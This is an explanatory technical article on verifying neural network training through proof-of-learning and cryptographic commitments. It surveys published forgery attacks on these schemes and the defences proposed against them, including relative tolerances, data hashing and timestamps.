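# Cryptographic commitments in the verification of neural network training, and the cost of cryptographic proofs for deep networks

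## What does a training-verification protocol check, and what can cryptography contribute?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. Verifying training means showing someone who was not present that a given set of weights came from a given training run. Researchers have tried two main approaches. In the first, the developer logs the run so that a second party can recompute parts of it. This adds little computation, but the best-known scheme of this kind turned out to accept forgeries that take little computation to produce. In the second, the developer supplies a cryptographic proof that the whole computation was correct. This gives a much stronger guarantee, but requires so much computation that it has long been impractical for deep networks. Cryptographic commitments fall between these two approaches.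 They are short values that fix a piece of data so that its owner cannot swap it later.

Suppose a developer publishes an image classifier and claims to have trained it only on 50,000 licensed photographs. A doubter who downloads the model can run it and measure its accuracy, but she cannot tell from its weights which photographs it was trained on. Statistical tests known as membership inference attacks estimate whether a given example was in the training data, and they would give her some evidence about single photographs, but not about the run as a whole. Inspecting the photographs would not be enough either, because the developer may have trained on a different dataset, as Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025). She needs a link between the data and the weights. The party that must supply this link is the prover, and the party that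 checks it is the verifier.

Such a link has at least three uses, and the likely form of cheating differs between them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the paper that first formalised the idea, describes two of them. The first is an ownership dispute, in which two parties claim the same weights, one having stolen or copied them, and a court or similar body has to decide between them. The thief has the finished model but no training history for it, so the question is whether he can invent one. The second is outsourced training, where a model's owner spreads the work over machines that belong to other people. A worker may return wrong results because of faulty hardware or malice. The owner supplied the data, so only the computation is in doubt.

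Reuel and colleagues describe the regulator's problem as confirming or refuting a claim that a given model was trained on a given dataset. Companies could use the answer to show that they comply with data-protection law, and governments could use it to check one another's compliance with international rules. Secrecy often complicates the task. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of banks that want to train a joint model of creditworthiness. The EU AI Act singles out that application, so the banks have to keep the model open to audit while protecting their customers' records. Unlike a model thief, the developer in a regulatory case did train the model, owns plenty of hardware, and may be lying only about the data that went into it.

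### Training as a trail of steps

Nearly all deep networks learn by some variant of stochastic gradient descent. Training starts from random weights, W₀. At each step the program takes a small group of examples, the batch, and measures the network's average error on it, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves every weight a little the other way:

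W_t = W_{t−1} − η · ∇L(W_{t−1})

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. A pseudo-random number generator sets the starting weights and shuffles the examples into batches. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same starting weights and shuffling. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run. Developers already keep checkpoints so that a crash doesn't erase the whole run.

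Verification by recomputation depends on one property of this process. The next weights depend on the current weights, the batch and the settings, and not on anything earlier. Someone who has the checkpoint at step 5,000 and the next hundred batches can recompute step 5,100 without repeating the first 5,000. (If the training method keeps a running state of its own, such as an average of past gradients, that state has to go into the checkpoint too.)

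### Proof-of-learning, step by step

Proof-of-learning turns this property into a protocol. During training the prover builds up a record with four parts, which Jia and colleagues write as (𝕎, 𝕀, ℍ, 𝔸):

- 𝕎 holds the weights. The prover saves them only at every k-th step, and k is the checkpoint interval.
- 𝕀 holds the indices of the examples in each batch, in order.
- ℍ holds a signature of the data in each batch, a short fingerprint that the verifier can later compare with the data itself.
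- 𝔸 holds auxiliary information: the architecture, the loss function, the learning rate and the other settings.

When training ends, the prover encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the result with a timestamp.

The verifier first checks the signature and decrypts the record, then examines the starting weights. If the prover claims a random start, the verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer to check whether its weights plausibly came from the claimed distribution. In the paper's experiments on two image classifiers, at least one layer failed this test after an average of seven training steps for the smaller network and a single step for the larger one. If the prover started from an existing model instead, that model needs its own proof-of-learning. Without this rule, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim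 that the stolen weights were a random start.

Next comes replay. The verifier loads a logged checkpoint W_t, asks for the data in the next k batches, compares these with the fingerprints in ℍ, and runs the k steps. The result is a set of weights W′_{t+k}, which the verifier compares with the logged W_{t+k}. The stretch passes if

d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. One stretch outside the tolerance is enough to reject the whole record.

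The verifier has to allow some difference between the replayed and logged weights because the same training step, run twice from the same weights on the same batch, gives slightly different numbers. Graphics processors and their software libraries introduce small variations, and later steps amplify them. Jia and colleagues measured this reproduction error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The error was about 0.001 for a single step. When they repeated the entire run from the same initial weights with the same batches, it was about 0.955, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. The verifier therefore learns almost nothing by comparing the end points of two full runs. With frequent checkpoints, the verifier starts each replay from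 logged weights, so the error has no time to grow. The tolerance then has to be larger than the largest error an honest run produces and smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

The verifier replays only some of the training. In the 2021 design, she computes how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and replays the Q largest moves in every epoch. She picks the largest because honest steps tend to be small, while a forger who joins unrelated pieces of training leaves a jump. Jia and colleagues tried this forgery by training a fresh network for a while, attaching a genuine stretch of extra training that began at the stolen weights, and presenting the two as one run. The jump where the two pieces met was far larger than any honest update, so replaying the single largest update per epoch would have caught it. A verifier who picked the same number of steps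 at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of replaying the jump.

Acceptance means that the run started from an acceptable initial state and that each stretch of training the verifier replayed, using the logged data and settings, leads from one logged checkpoint to roughly the next. Anything the verifier concludes about the stretches it did not replay is an inference. Replay also does not show that the photographs were licensed or correctly labelled.

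The protocol requires that checking a training record take no more computation, on average, than training, and that forging one take at least as much as training. Under this definition, a false record that takes as much computation to produce as a real one does not count as dishonest. That is sensible for an ownership dispute, since a thief who has to do as much computation as the original training gains little by the theft. It fits the regulator's case less well, because a developer who wants to hide the use of forbidden data may be willing to spend a second training run's worth of computation on a forgery.

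### What the log costs to store

Proof-of-learning requires a checkpoint with a full copy of the weights every k steps, so the record of a run with E epochs of S steps each contains E·S/k copies. On CIFAR-10, 50,000 images in batches of 128 make 390.6 batches per epoch. A run that keeps the last, incomplete batch takes 391 steps per epoch, or 78,200 steps over 200 epochs. Jia and colleagues count 390 steps per epoch, or 78,000 in total.

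ResNet-20, the smaller of their two networks, has about 270,000 weights, according to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a later critique by largely the same group. At 32 bits (four bytes) per weight, one checkpoint takes about 1.1 MB, and saving one per epoch takes about 216 MB for the whole run, which is trivial to store. The total grows in proportion to the number of weights, and it also grows as k shrinks. The table gives figures for ResNet-20 and for a network of seven billion weights, a modest size for a language model, on the same schedule. Its last two columns assume that the verifier replays one interval per epoch, and they use Jia and colleagues' formulas for the computation that verification requires and the expected amount of data the verifier needs.

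| Checkpoint every | Copies stored | 270,000 weights | 7 billion weights | Steps replayed | Share of the data the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 steps (one epoch) | 200 | 216 MB | 5.6 TB | 78,000 | 100% |
| 39 steps | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 56 TB | 7,800 | practically 100% |
| 1 step | 78,000 | 84 GB | 2,200 TB | 200 | about 40% |

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the verifier's work but increases the prover's storage. With one checkpoint per epoch, the log is no larger than in ordinary practice, but a verifier who replays one interval in every epoch repeats the entire training run. If the prover saves a checkpoint at every step, the verifier repeats only a quarter of one per cent of the run, but the prover has to store 390 times as much. Saving the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 halves the storage but doesn't change how it grows, and Jia and colleagues report that the lower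 precision adds very little error. Reuel and colleagues still list scaling proof-of-learning to the training budgets of today's large models as an open problem.

The last column matters for anyone with private data, because even the least demanding check in the table shows the verifier about 20,000 of the 50,000 images. The check in the middle row exposes nearly all of them.

### The cryptographic tools

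Two groups of concepts recur in this field. The older and simpler group covers a data file's identity, who vouched for it, and when it existed.

A hash function maps a file of any size to a short string, typically 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same string. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated string. A training log can therefore record 32 bytes in place of a checkpoint, whether the checkpoint is 1.1 MB or 28 GB, provided someone keeps the original for later comparison.

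A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. A signed training log ties the prover to the log's exact contents, but it is not evidence that those contents are true.

To make a commitment, the prover publishes a short value computed from the data, and later opens it by revealing the data. The commitment is binding if the prover cannot open it to any other data, and hiding if the value reveals nothing about the data before it is opened. A plain hash is binding but may not be hiding, because someone who suspects that a particular photograph is in the dataset can hash it and compare the hashes. Adding a secret random string to the data before hashing prevents this. A developer could commit to the training set before the run and afterwards open only the batches that the verifier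 wants to replay. For use after training, Lycklama and colleagues describe schemes in which a regulator signs a hash-based commitment to an approved model, so that customers can later confirm that a prediction came from that model.

A Merkle tree is a practical way to commit to many items at once. The prover hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To open one item, the prover reveals it together with the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. For 50,000 images, that path has 16 hashes, about 500 bytes. One 32-byte root can commit the prover to the whole dataset, and the prover can open a single batch without showing the other images.

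A timestamp shows that a value existed by a certain date. A trusted service can issue one, or the prover can publish the value in a public ledger whose past entries nobody can change. In an ownership dispute, an earlier timestamp supports a party's claim. Fang and colleagues insist on timestamping the record at submission, since otherwise a thief could submit a copy of the victim's record as their own. But a timestamp sets only the latest date at which the value could have been created, so it doesn't stop a developer from inventing a training log after training and having it stamped.

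The second group of concepts describes proofs about computations. For example, a prover might show that they have a dataset that matches one commitment, and that running a specific training algorithm on it produces weights that match another.

Completeness means that an honest prover passes, which is not guaranteed when the check tolerates noise. Jia and colleagues write the chance of acceptance as a product over all replayed stretches, so if each of 200 stretches of honest training passes with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the whole record passes only about 82 per cent of the time. A developer facing a regulator would want better odds, which is one reason to set a loose tolerance.

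Soundness is the opposite requirement, a bound on the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. A regulator cares about this property most. Designers of cryptographic proof systems can usually make the bound low enough to ignore, as long as the cheater cannot solve certain mathematical problems widely believed to be hard. Proof-of-learning came without such a bound. It relied on experiments and on an explicit conjecture that working backwards from finished weights always takes at least as much computation as training forwards.

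A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. With such a proof, the banks could show, without revealing any customer records, that they had trained on the data they committed to. Replay cannot provide this privacy, as the table shows.

A succinct proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation it covers. A regulator with an ordinary computer could check a succinct proof of a training run that took a data centre months. But succinctness doesn't limit the work the prover must do to produce the proof, and for deep networks that work is the main difficulty.

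### Why some of these tools are cheap and others are not

The computation needed to hash data depends on the number of bytes, while the computation needed to prove a calculation depends on the number of operations in it, and training performs a very large number of operations per byte that it reads or stores.

In the CIFAR-10 example, the 50,000 images take up about 154 MB. If the prover follows the 2021 protocol and hashes the batch at every step, it hashes the full dataset 200 times, or about 31 GB in total. The checkpoints add 0.2 GB. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second needs about half a minute for this, spread over the whole training run. Signing adds almost no time, because the prover signs the short hash rather than the file.

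One pass of one image through ResNet-20 takes about 41 million multiplications, and computing the gradient takes roughly 82 million more. Training on 50,000 images for 200 epochs therefore takes about 1.2 quadrillion multiplications, for a network that is tiny by current standards. A proof of the full run has to account for all of them, and the prover must translate each one into a form that the proof system can handle, which takes far more work than the multiplication itself. This overhead is a problem even for the simpler task of proving facts about a finished model. Reuel and colleagues identify it as the obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs in audits of larger systems.

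Hashing takes little computation when a computer can see the data it is hashing. It takes far more inside a secure computation, where several parties jointly process data that none of them may see in full, because every small operation of the hash function becomes part of the protected computation. Lycklama and colleagues built a different method for checking that the inputs to such a computation match earlier commitments. It ran up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they compared it with, which used hashing and another established kind of commitment. A training-verification proposal that "only adds a hash" can therefore require much more computation if someone later has to prove something about that hash.

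Commitments and timestamps cannot show that one piece of data was computed from another. Suppose a developer commits to a set of licensed photographs on Monday, trains on a different collection during the week, and commits to the resulting weights on Friday. Both commitments are binding, correctly timestamped, and open correctly, but the claim that the model was trained on the licensed photographs is still false. Linking the weights to the data requires either re-running the computation or proving it. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for regulators that combines commitments with re-running. As Reuel and colleagues summarise it, the developer saves hashed snapshots of the weights during training along with a description of the run, and a computing cluster that both sides trust checks whether the run described would have produced those weights. They also list obstacles,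 including the randomness of training and the difficulty of building a cluster that everyone trusts.

### Which cryptography the 2021 scheme kept

Jia and colleagues knew the literature on proofs of computation but decided against using such proofs for the training steps. Existing work on neural networks had mostly dealt with inference, the use of a finished model, and required changing the algorithm to fit a proof system. They wanted a scheme that left the architecture and training algorithm alone, worked for any kind of model, and added little to the prover's already large computational load. Recomputing the training steps is the simplest way to check them, and a developer who already saves checkpoints has done most of the logging. Fang and colleagues later described the choice as trading rigorous security guarantees for scalability to deep learning. They also said the rigorous approach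 had made little progress because it is hard to express an optimisation process such as training in a form from which a cryptographic proof can be generated efficiently.

The protocol retains only cryptography that requires little computation. Encryption under the verifier's public key stops outsiders from copying the record. The prover's signature and the timestamp establish whose record it is and by when it existed. The signatures of the training data commit the prover to that data, which matters most when the prover keeps it private until asked for it. Without them, a dishonest prover could publish a plausible-looking sequence of weights, wait for the verifier to choose which stretches to check, and then fabricate data to fit only those stretches.

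The paper also considers hashing the weights into a Merkle tree, which would make the log much smaller, but rejects the idea because of the reproduction error. The verifier's replayed weights differ slightly from the logged ones, and even a slight difference produces a completely different hash, so the verifier couldn't tell a near match from a fraud. The paper mentions hash functions that map similar inputs to similar outputs as a possible remedy and leaves the design to future work.

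Checks on the weights and settings, and the choice of which stretches of training to replay, therefore relied on the tolerance and on a rule of thumb about large updates. Attackers soon found ways to forge records with much less computation than training requires. Fang and colleagues, whose forgeries needed the least computation of any up to then, suggested extending the commitment from the data to other parts of the protocol to reduce what a dishonest prover can still manipulate.

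## Why could proof-of-learning not be proved secure?

Attacks have defeated proof-of-learning in practice. Repairing the scheme against known forgeries is fairly easy, but nobody can prove that the repaired version would resist new ones. Such a proof would require answers to open questions in optimisation about how neural networks learn.

### The dispute over the first forgeries

Jia and colleagues had backed their scheme with experiments and a conjecture. Later the same year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) claimed a counterexample in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They reported that a forger who has the finished model and is allowed to slightly alter the training images can use less computation than training takes to build a record that passes replay.

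They tested this on the two networks and datasets that Jia and colleagues used, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Their first method failed. On CIFAR-10, it took as long as honest training and left a reproduction error about eight times that of an honest record. Two refined versions took less time than training and produced smaller errors than honest records do, as long as the forged record's length was within a certain range. They still worked when the owner and the forger held different halves of CIFAR-10, and when the forger's graphics processor was much slower than the owner's.

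Fang, Jia and colleagues, from the group behind proof-of-learning, objected in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that Zhang and colleagues' result depended on favourable settings. Zhang and colleagues had saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, but the verifier chooses that interval, and the attack failed on CIFAR-100 with a checkpoint every 10 steps. The reproduction errors in the attack paper, including those of the honest records, were also about ten times smaller than in the original experiments. The group could get errors that small only by creating and checking the record on the same machine, and inferred that Zhang and colleagues had done so.

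The objection about the interval is only partly fair. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2021 paper suggested one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, so their own setting was stricter than recommended. Fang and colleagues inferred the objection about the machine from the size of the errors, before they had seen any of the attackers' code. They conceded that the original scheme had vulnerabilities but thought these were easy to address, mainly by publishing hashes of the training data instead of the data itself, so that a forger would have nothing to alter.

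In 2022, Fang and colleagues, largely the same group, criticised the scheme much more harshly. They found that a forger who has only the final weights can exploit a fixed tolerance to pass even a verifier who replays every stretch, with less than a fortieth of the computation the earlier attack needs. They also found that a forger who knows how many updates the verifier replays per epoch can steer her towards genuine ones. The forgery that exploits the tolerance needs neither the owner's training data nor a convenient checkpoint interval, so the remedies in the group's own reply would not have stopped it.

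Zhang and colleagues were therefore right that false proofs can be made with little computation, and their critics had good reason to call the group's particular proofs fragile. Reuel and colleagues cite both attack papers and list a proof-of-learning that withstands adversaries as an open problem.

### Two jobs and three assumptions

In Fang and colleagues' analysis, the verifier must check whether the logged steps are valid, meaning that the training described in the log could have produced them. She must also establish precedence, meaning that the prover made the record before or during training rather than constructing it afterwards from the finished model.

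A forger can cheat the verifier in two ways. He can submit a record with at least one update that honest training could not have produced, and hope that she misses it. Or he can submit a record in which every update is genuine training, but which took little computation to assemble because he already knew the final weights. Zhang and colleagues believed that their forged records were of the second kind. Fang and colleagues attribute that attack's success to the loose tolerance, which let invalid steps go undetected. Fang's group also made two forgeries, and both contain invalid steps.

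To do both jobs reliably, the verifier needs three assumptions to hold:

- **Reproducibility.** If she replays any honest step with the same data and settings, she obtains weights within δ of the logged ones.
- **Representativeness.** Some subset of the updates, smaller than the whole record, contains an invalid update whenever the record does.
- **Cheapness.** No algorithm that starts from the dataset and the final weights can produce an acceptable record for less, on average, than honest training costs.

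Reproducibility and representativeness concern valid steps, and cheapness concerns precedence. A proof of security requires that the verifier be able to find a suitable δ and a suitable subset, not only that they exist.

### Why nobody can compute the right tolerance

Hardware noise and cheating can both make the reproduction error large. *PoLO* (2025), a later scheme that adds ownership watermarks to training, treats natural variation between honest runs and deliberate forgery as distinct phenomena. They do have different causes, but the original check can distinguish them only by the size of the error.

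Jia and colleagues used a single tolerance for the whole run. This assumes that the error has the same distribution at every step, which Fang and colleagues call oversimplified. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that honest errors are usually larger early in training than late. In *OVIG*, a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they replayed honest training on different graphics processors and compared gradients. A tolerance loose enough for the first epochs is therefore looser than honest training needs in the later ones, and a forger can exploit the difference.

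The natural fix is to set a separate tolerance for each step, as tight as possible without rejecting honest work. Fang and colleagues proved that such a tolerance exists. Suppose the prover repeats one training step many times from the same checkpoint. Noise scatters the results around a mean. Let p(δ) be the probability that an honest result lands within distance δ of that mean. If the scatter is continuous, so that no single result has a positive probability, p(δ) rises continuously from 0 towards 1 as δ grows. For any acceptance rate τ that the verifier asks for, there is a smallest δ with p(δ) = τ. Computers round their numbers, so the scatter is never exactly continuous. The argument also works for other measures of distance, including the angle-based cosine similarity.

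A matching result holds for false steps. If they also follow a continuous distribution, and the verifier will accept at most a share λ of them, then there is a largest tolerance that respects this limit. If honest steps need a larger tolerance than this, no tolerance meets both demands, and the verifier has to either reject honest provers or accept forgers.

Neither result gives the tolerance the verifier should use. The smallest tolerance depends on how the noise is distributed at that particular checkpoint, which depends on the prover's hardware and software. She also needs to know the far tail of that distribution. If she replays 200 stretches and wants to accept 99 per cent of honest records, she has to accept each honest stretch with a probability of about 99.995 per cent, assuming that the errors are independent. She therefore has to know the error that only about one in 20,000 honest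 repetitions would exceed, but the log contains only one run of each stretch. The limit for false steps is even harder to determine, because a forger can study the rule first and choose his updates accordingly. Fang and colleagues leave open both how to construct the optimal check and whether a forger could get past it.

They do offer a practical improvement. Write g for the update in the log (the change in the weights over a stretch) and g′ for the update the verifier obtains on replay. In place of a fixed δ, she accepts the stretch if

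‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and α is a constant she chooses. With a fixed tolerance, two very short updates always pass, whichever way they point, because the difference between two short vectors is short. The relative tolerance shrinks along with the updates.

It also limits how far the two updates can differ in direction. With α = 1, the difference g − g′ is the shortest side of the triangle formed by the two updates, so the angle between them must be below 60 degrees. With α = 0.5, the limit is about 29 degrees. Fang and colleagues argue that direction matters because honest training succeeds despite the noise. If noise regularly reversed the updates, the network would not learn.

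They report that with α = 1 the rule stops all the attacks known at the time. The experiment they show covers the two that exploited the tolerance, their own and the one by Zhang and colleagues. They also checked that the rule does not reject honest provers who take small steps, and a model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller passed in all five runs. They do not claim that the rule is optimal. The angle between honest updates also varies with the machine and the software library, so choosing α raises the same difficulty as choosing δ. The rule would also reject honest updates if they shrank to the size of the noise.

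Four years later, the best available method was still to measure the noise and add a margin. Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten models of graphics processor, recorded how far the gradients differed, and tripled the result to set the limit they used against attacks. Even without the tripling, they rejected fewer than half a per cent of honest steps. They calibrated on the early part of training, where the differences are larger, which protects honest provers but makes the limit looser than necessary later on. An attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it failed to plant chosen behaviour in the model in every setting they tested. The same kind of attack on proof-of-learning's comparison of weights succeeded in some settings even with a checkpoint at every step, so frequent checkpoints alone do not make the 2021 check secure. Su and colleagues aim to detect only those deviations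 from the agreed training that show up in the gradients.

### Why checking the largest updates is predictable

Even with a perfect tolerance, a verifier would have to replay the entire run unless she could rely on a sample. If every update in a representative subset passes, the whole record is valid. The complete set of updates is trivially representative, but replaying it means repeating the training.

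Jia and colleagues proposed that the verifier replay the largest updates in each epoch. This catches a thief who joins unrelated pieces of training, but not one who knows the rule. The thief writes the training record, so he controls how large each update in it is. He can work out in advance which updates the verifier will replay, and do honest training only for those. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the verifier replayed five updates per epoch and picked the five genuine ones every time. The verifier would have caught the forgery only by replaying more updates than the thief expected.

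A better rule for selecting updates to check is hard to find. Under the largest-updates rule, the verifier considers each update in isolation, whereas a representative subset has to support conclusions about updates outside it. To find such a subset, the verifier would have to identify updates without which training could not have reached its final state, or updates that could not exist unless the earlier ones were correct. People who design optimisers have long studied such questions without settling them. Picking stretches at random makes the checks unpredictable, but it catches a false stretch only with some probability, which is small when the record contains just one.

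### Why cheapness is an open question

Suppose the verifier had a perfect tolerance and replayed everything. She would then know that each step was valid, but she still would not know who trained the model. A forger who could find a valid path to the stolen weights for less than the price of training would pass honestly, in a sense, and still be a thief. The cheapness assumption rules him out:

E[C(F(D, W_T))] ≥ E[C(P)]

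Here F is any algorithm that takes the dataset D and the final weights W_T and produces an acceptable record, and P is a record from honest training that ends at the same weights. C is the resources needed to produce a record, and E is an average, used because training involves chance.

The assumption holds only if knowing the final weights does not significantly reduce the computation needed to find a valid training path to them. For simple models such as linear regression, the loss has a single lowest point, and anyone who trains for long enough arrives at the same weights. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and many valid paths lead to each. It is an open question in learning theory whether knowing one of these points makes it easier to compute a path to it.

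Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 repeatedly, changing only the random starting weights and the random sampling of the data. The final weights of two such runs were on average about 71.5 apart, while the weight vector of a single model had a length of about 55.5. Two vectors of that length at right angles would be 78.5 apart, so the runs had ended up in almost unrelated directions. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the distance was about 58.1 and the length about 44.6. These distances far exceeded the reproduction error. That comparison is more useful than the group's statistical test of whether the true distance might be zero, since any two models that differ at all are some distance apart.

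So a forger has to use the stolen weights to steer the training of his own model towards them. Fang and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, even giving the forger the owner's training data. Reordering the data looked unworkable, because no single training example moved his model closer to the stolen one, whether his model was new or had already trained for 200 epochs. Synthetic data also failed, because learning the task and approaching the stolen weights often conflicted. The researchers then let the forger tamper with the optimiser's internal state, which the scheme's threat model does not allow. His model moved steadily closer, but it was still far from the target after as much computation as an honest run.

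They also derived two properties that any cheap forging method would have to have. Call a method c-cheap if its expected cost is less than a fraction c of the honest cost. Suppose first that the forger has no clever method and simply draws honest runs that end at the stolen weights until one happens to be cheap. The probability that a single run is cheap enough is at most

Var(C) / ((1 − c)² E²)

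where E and Var(C) are the mean and variance of the honest cost. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean and he wants to halve his costs (c = 0.5), this probability is at most 4 per cent. He would need at least 27 runs for a two-in-three chance of success, which costs far more than he saves. A method that did better than luck would, most of the time, have to produce records of a kind that honest training rarely produces. In principle, a verifier could look for this concentration. But these are conditions that a cheap method must satisfy, and they do not show that no such method exists.

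For these reasons, Fang and colleagues believe that nobody currently has a low-compute way to make a valid backdated record for a deep network. They add that no set of experiments can cover every attack.

Proof-of-learning relies on the conjecture that forging a proof takes at least as much computation as training the network. Cryptography also relies on unproved conjectures, so the lack of a proof does not by itself make this one a bad foundation. But a cryptographic conjecture concerns one precisely stated problem, which many people have attacked over decades and which designers can make harder by using longer keys or hashes. The proof-of-learning conjecture has to hold for every combination of architecture, dataset and optimiser that a prover might use. Progress in machine learning could also undermine it, as Fang and colleagues expect better forgeries of this type to come from advances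 in learning theory and the new optimisers that these make possible. They concluded that a formal proof of robustness was out of reach for the time being, and proposed relying more on cryptographic commitments, whose security does not depend on how networks learn.

### Assuming the limits openly

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, accepted that some limit on the forger has to be assumed and stated it explicitly. They assume that, without using the stolen model, the forger cannot find a training method that produces it with less computation than the owner's method took. They also assume that he cannot find data that produce a chosen update with less computation than it takes to compute that update, unless his training program gives the same output whatever the data. They support the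 second assumption by arguing that checking an answer usually takes less work than finding one, which is plausible but not a proof.

Otherwise they assume the forger has the model, the owner's training data, every setting and even the random seed. In the 2021 scheme, the forger did not know how the owner had initialised the model or batched the data.

Within these limits they sort forgeries by two questions: whether the forger runs a rigged training program or invents the sequence of checkpoints first and the rest afterwards, and whether his data are genuine or fabricated. For forgeries with genuine data and a rigged program they prove an inequality,

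I(D; T) > I(D_f; T_f)

where T is the honest sequence of checkpoints, D the honest data, and T_f and D_f the forger's counterparts. The quantity I, mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An honest sequence of checkpoints carries more information about its training data, because the data alone steered it, whereas the stolen weights partly or wholly steered the forged one. The proof takes it as given that the output of a rigged program varies less with the data than the output of an honest one. If the data are fabricated, the checkpoints cannot lead back to realistic data at all.

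This leads to a test in which the verifier never sees the training data. She uses the checkpoints and the training program to construct a small set of synthetic images, chosen so that training on them roughly follows the path recorded in the log. She then trains three new networks on the synthetic images and measures their accuracy on real test images. When several parties claim the same model, she awards it to the party whose record gives the highest average accuracy.

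Chang and colleagues tested this on three networks, with seven forged records in each setting. The table gives the accuracy for the honest record divided by the accuracy for the most successful forgery on CIFAR-10. If this ratio is below 1, the verifier awards the model to a forger.

| Network | 10 synthetic images | 100 synthetic images | 500 synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
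| ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-34 | did not converge | 0.94 | 1.09 |

The honest party wins every time with 500 images, though by only 7 per cent for ResNet-18, and a forger wins every time with fewer. The experimenters could tell that 500 images were enough because they knew which record was honest, which a court would not know. The results on CIFAR-100 were more encouraging, with the ratio reaching 1.41 for ResNet-34 with 1,000 synthetic images. Chang and colleagues think the general trend suggests that the test improves with larger networks and harder datasets. They have not tried it on language models, whose size would put a heavy load on the verifier. They also have not strictly proved that an implementation picks the right claimant, and leave this to future work.

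Their test suits an ownership dispute, where the real owner has every reason to submit a record. It ranks records against each other and sets no standard that a single record has to meet, so a regulator examining one developer would have nothing to compare the record with.

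## What does each commitment prevent, and what does it leave open?

Proof-of-learning already logged a fingerprint of the training data at every step. Fang and colleagues propose relying more on cryptography: they would keep the fingerprints, stop publishing the data, timestamp the record, and commit to other parts of the protocol in the same way. How much a commitment achieves depends largely on when it is made, because the prover can rule out some of the choices that a forger exploits only by committing before training begins.

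### Committing to the data

Fang and colleagues argue that publishing the dataset, which the 2021 scheme allowed, is unnecessary and may violate privacy. In their version, the prover publishes only the hash of each batch and uses a secure channel to send the verifier any batches it requests. Keeping the data secret also makes forgery harder, since the attacks by Zhang and colleagues depended on having training data in experiments that the group mentions but does not present.

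The prover must include the hashes in the record when he submits it, so all the data must exist by then. A forger can no longer fabricate only the batches that the verifier asks for, which greatly increases the computation he needs. Suppose the CIFAR-10 run of 78,000 steps has a checkpoint at every step, and the verifier replays one step per epoch, or 200 in all. An honest step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, or running a batch through the network three times. Fang and colleagues estimate that fabricating a batch with Zhang and colleagues' method takes at least 44 forward passes, even if one round of adjustment is enough. At that minimum, fabricating 200 batches on request takes 8,800 forward passes, less than 4 per cent of the 234,000 that honest training takes. Fabricating all 78,000 batches takes about 3.4 million, nearly 15 times as many as honest training.

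The forger can respond with a shorter record. At 44 forward passes per step, forging still saves computation if the record has fewer than about 5,300 steps, so the verifier also has to check whether such a short run could have produced the model.

Fang and colleagues' own forgery avoids the problem. The forger draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen ones, records points along it as checkpoints, and declares a learning rate so close to zero that replaying a step hardly changes the weights. The data can be random noise, which the forger can hash as easily as real data.

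According to Fang and colleagues, a timestamp stops copied records and any other forgery that ends in exactly the owner's weights, because an earlier record already ends in them. This protection begins only when the owner obtains the stamp, so a thief who gets the weights before then can forge a record and have it stamped first. A thief can also train the stolen model a little further so that the final weights no longer match. The verifier then has to rely on the rule that a pre-trained starting model needs its own record.

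### Forged data

The hashes fix which data the record names. They would settle which data the developer used if only one batch could have produced each update, but a training update is an average over the batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, examined what follows from this. In their terms, a dataset D′ forges a dataset D if batches from D′ can reproduce every step of a log made with D, within the tolerance. They prove that one dataset can forge a whole class of others if it is varied enough. For all weights w that training passes through and every possible example x, D′ must contain an example x_i such that

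d(g(w, x), g(w, x_i)) ≤ ε

where g(w, x) is the result of a training step on x from the weights w, d is a distance, and ε is the tolerance. They add that such a universal forger could be difficult to construct.

In practice, a developer who wants to deny having used certain examples forges the record by searching for replacement batches. For each batch that contains those examples, the developer draws many random batches from the rest of the data and keeps the one whose update is closest to the logged update. The developer then blames the remaining difference on hardware noise.

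Suliman, Halimi and colleagues tested whether that excuse is plausible in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, on tabular data, images and text, and replayed every step ten times. At 32-bit precision on the original machine, the largest error from an honest replay was about one millionth. At both 32-bit and ordinary 16-bit precision, a forger who had to replace the entire batch produced an error at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, honest training was noisier and the forger's error was about 100 times larger.

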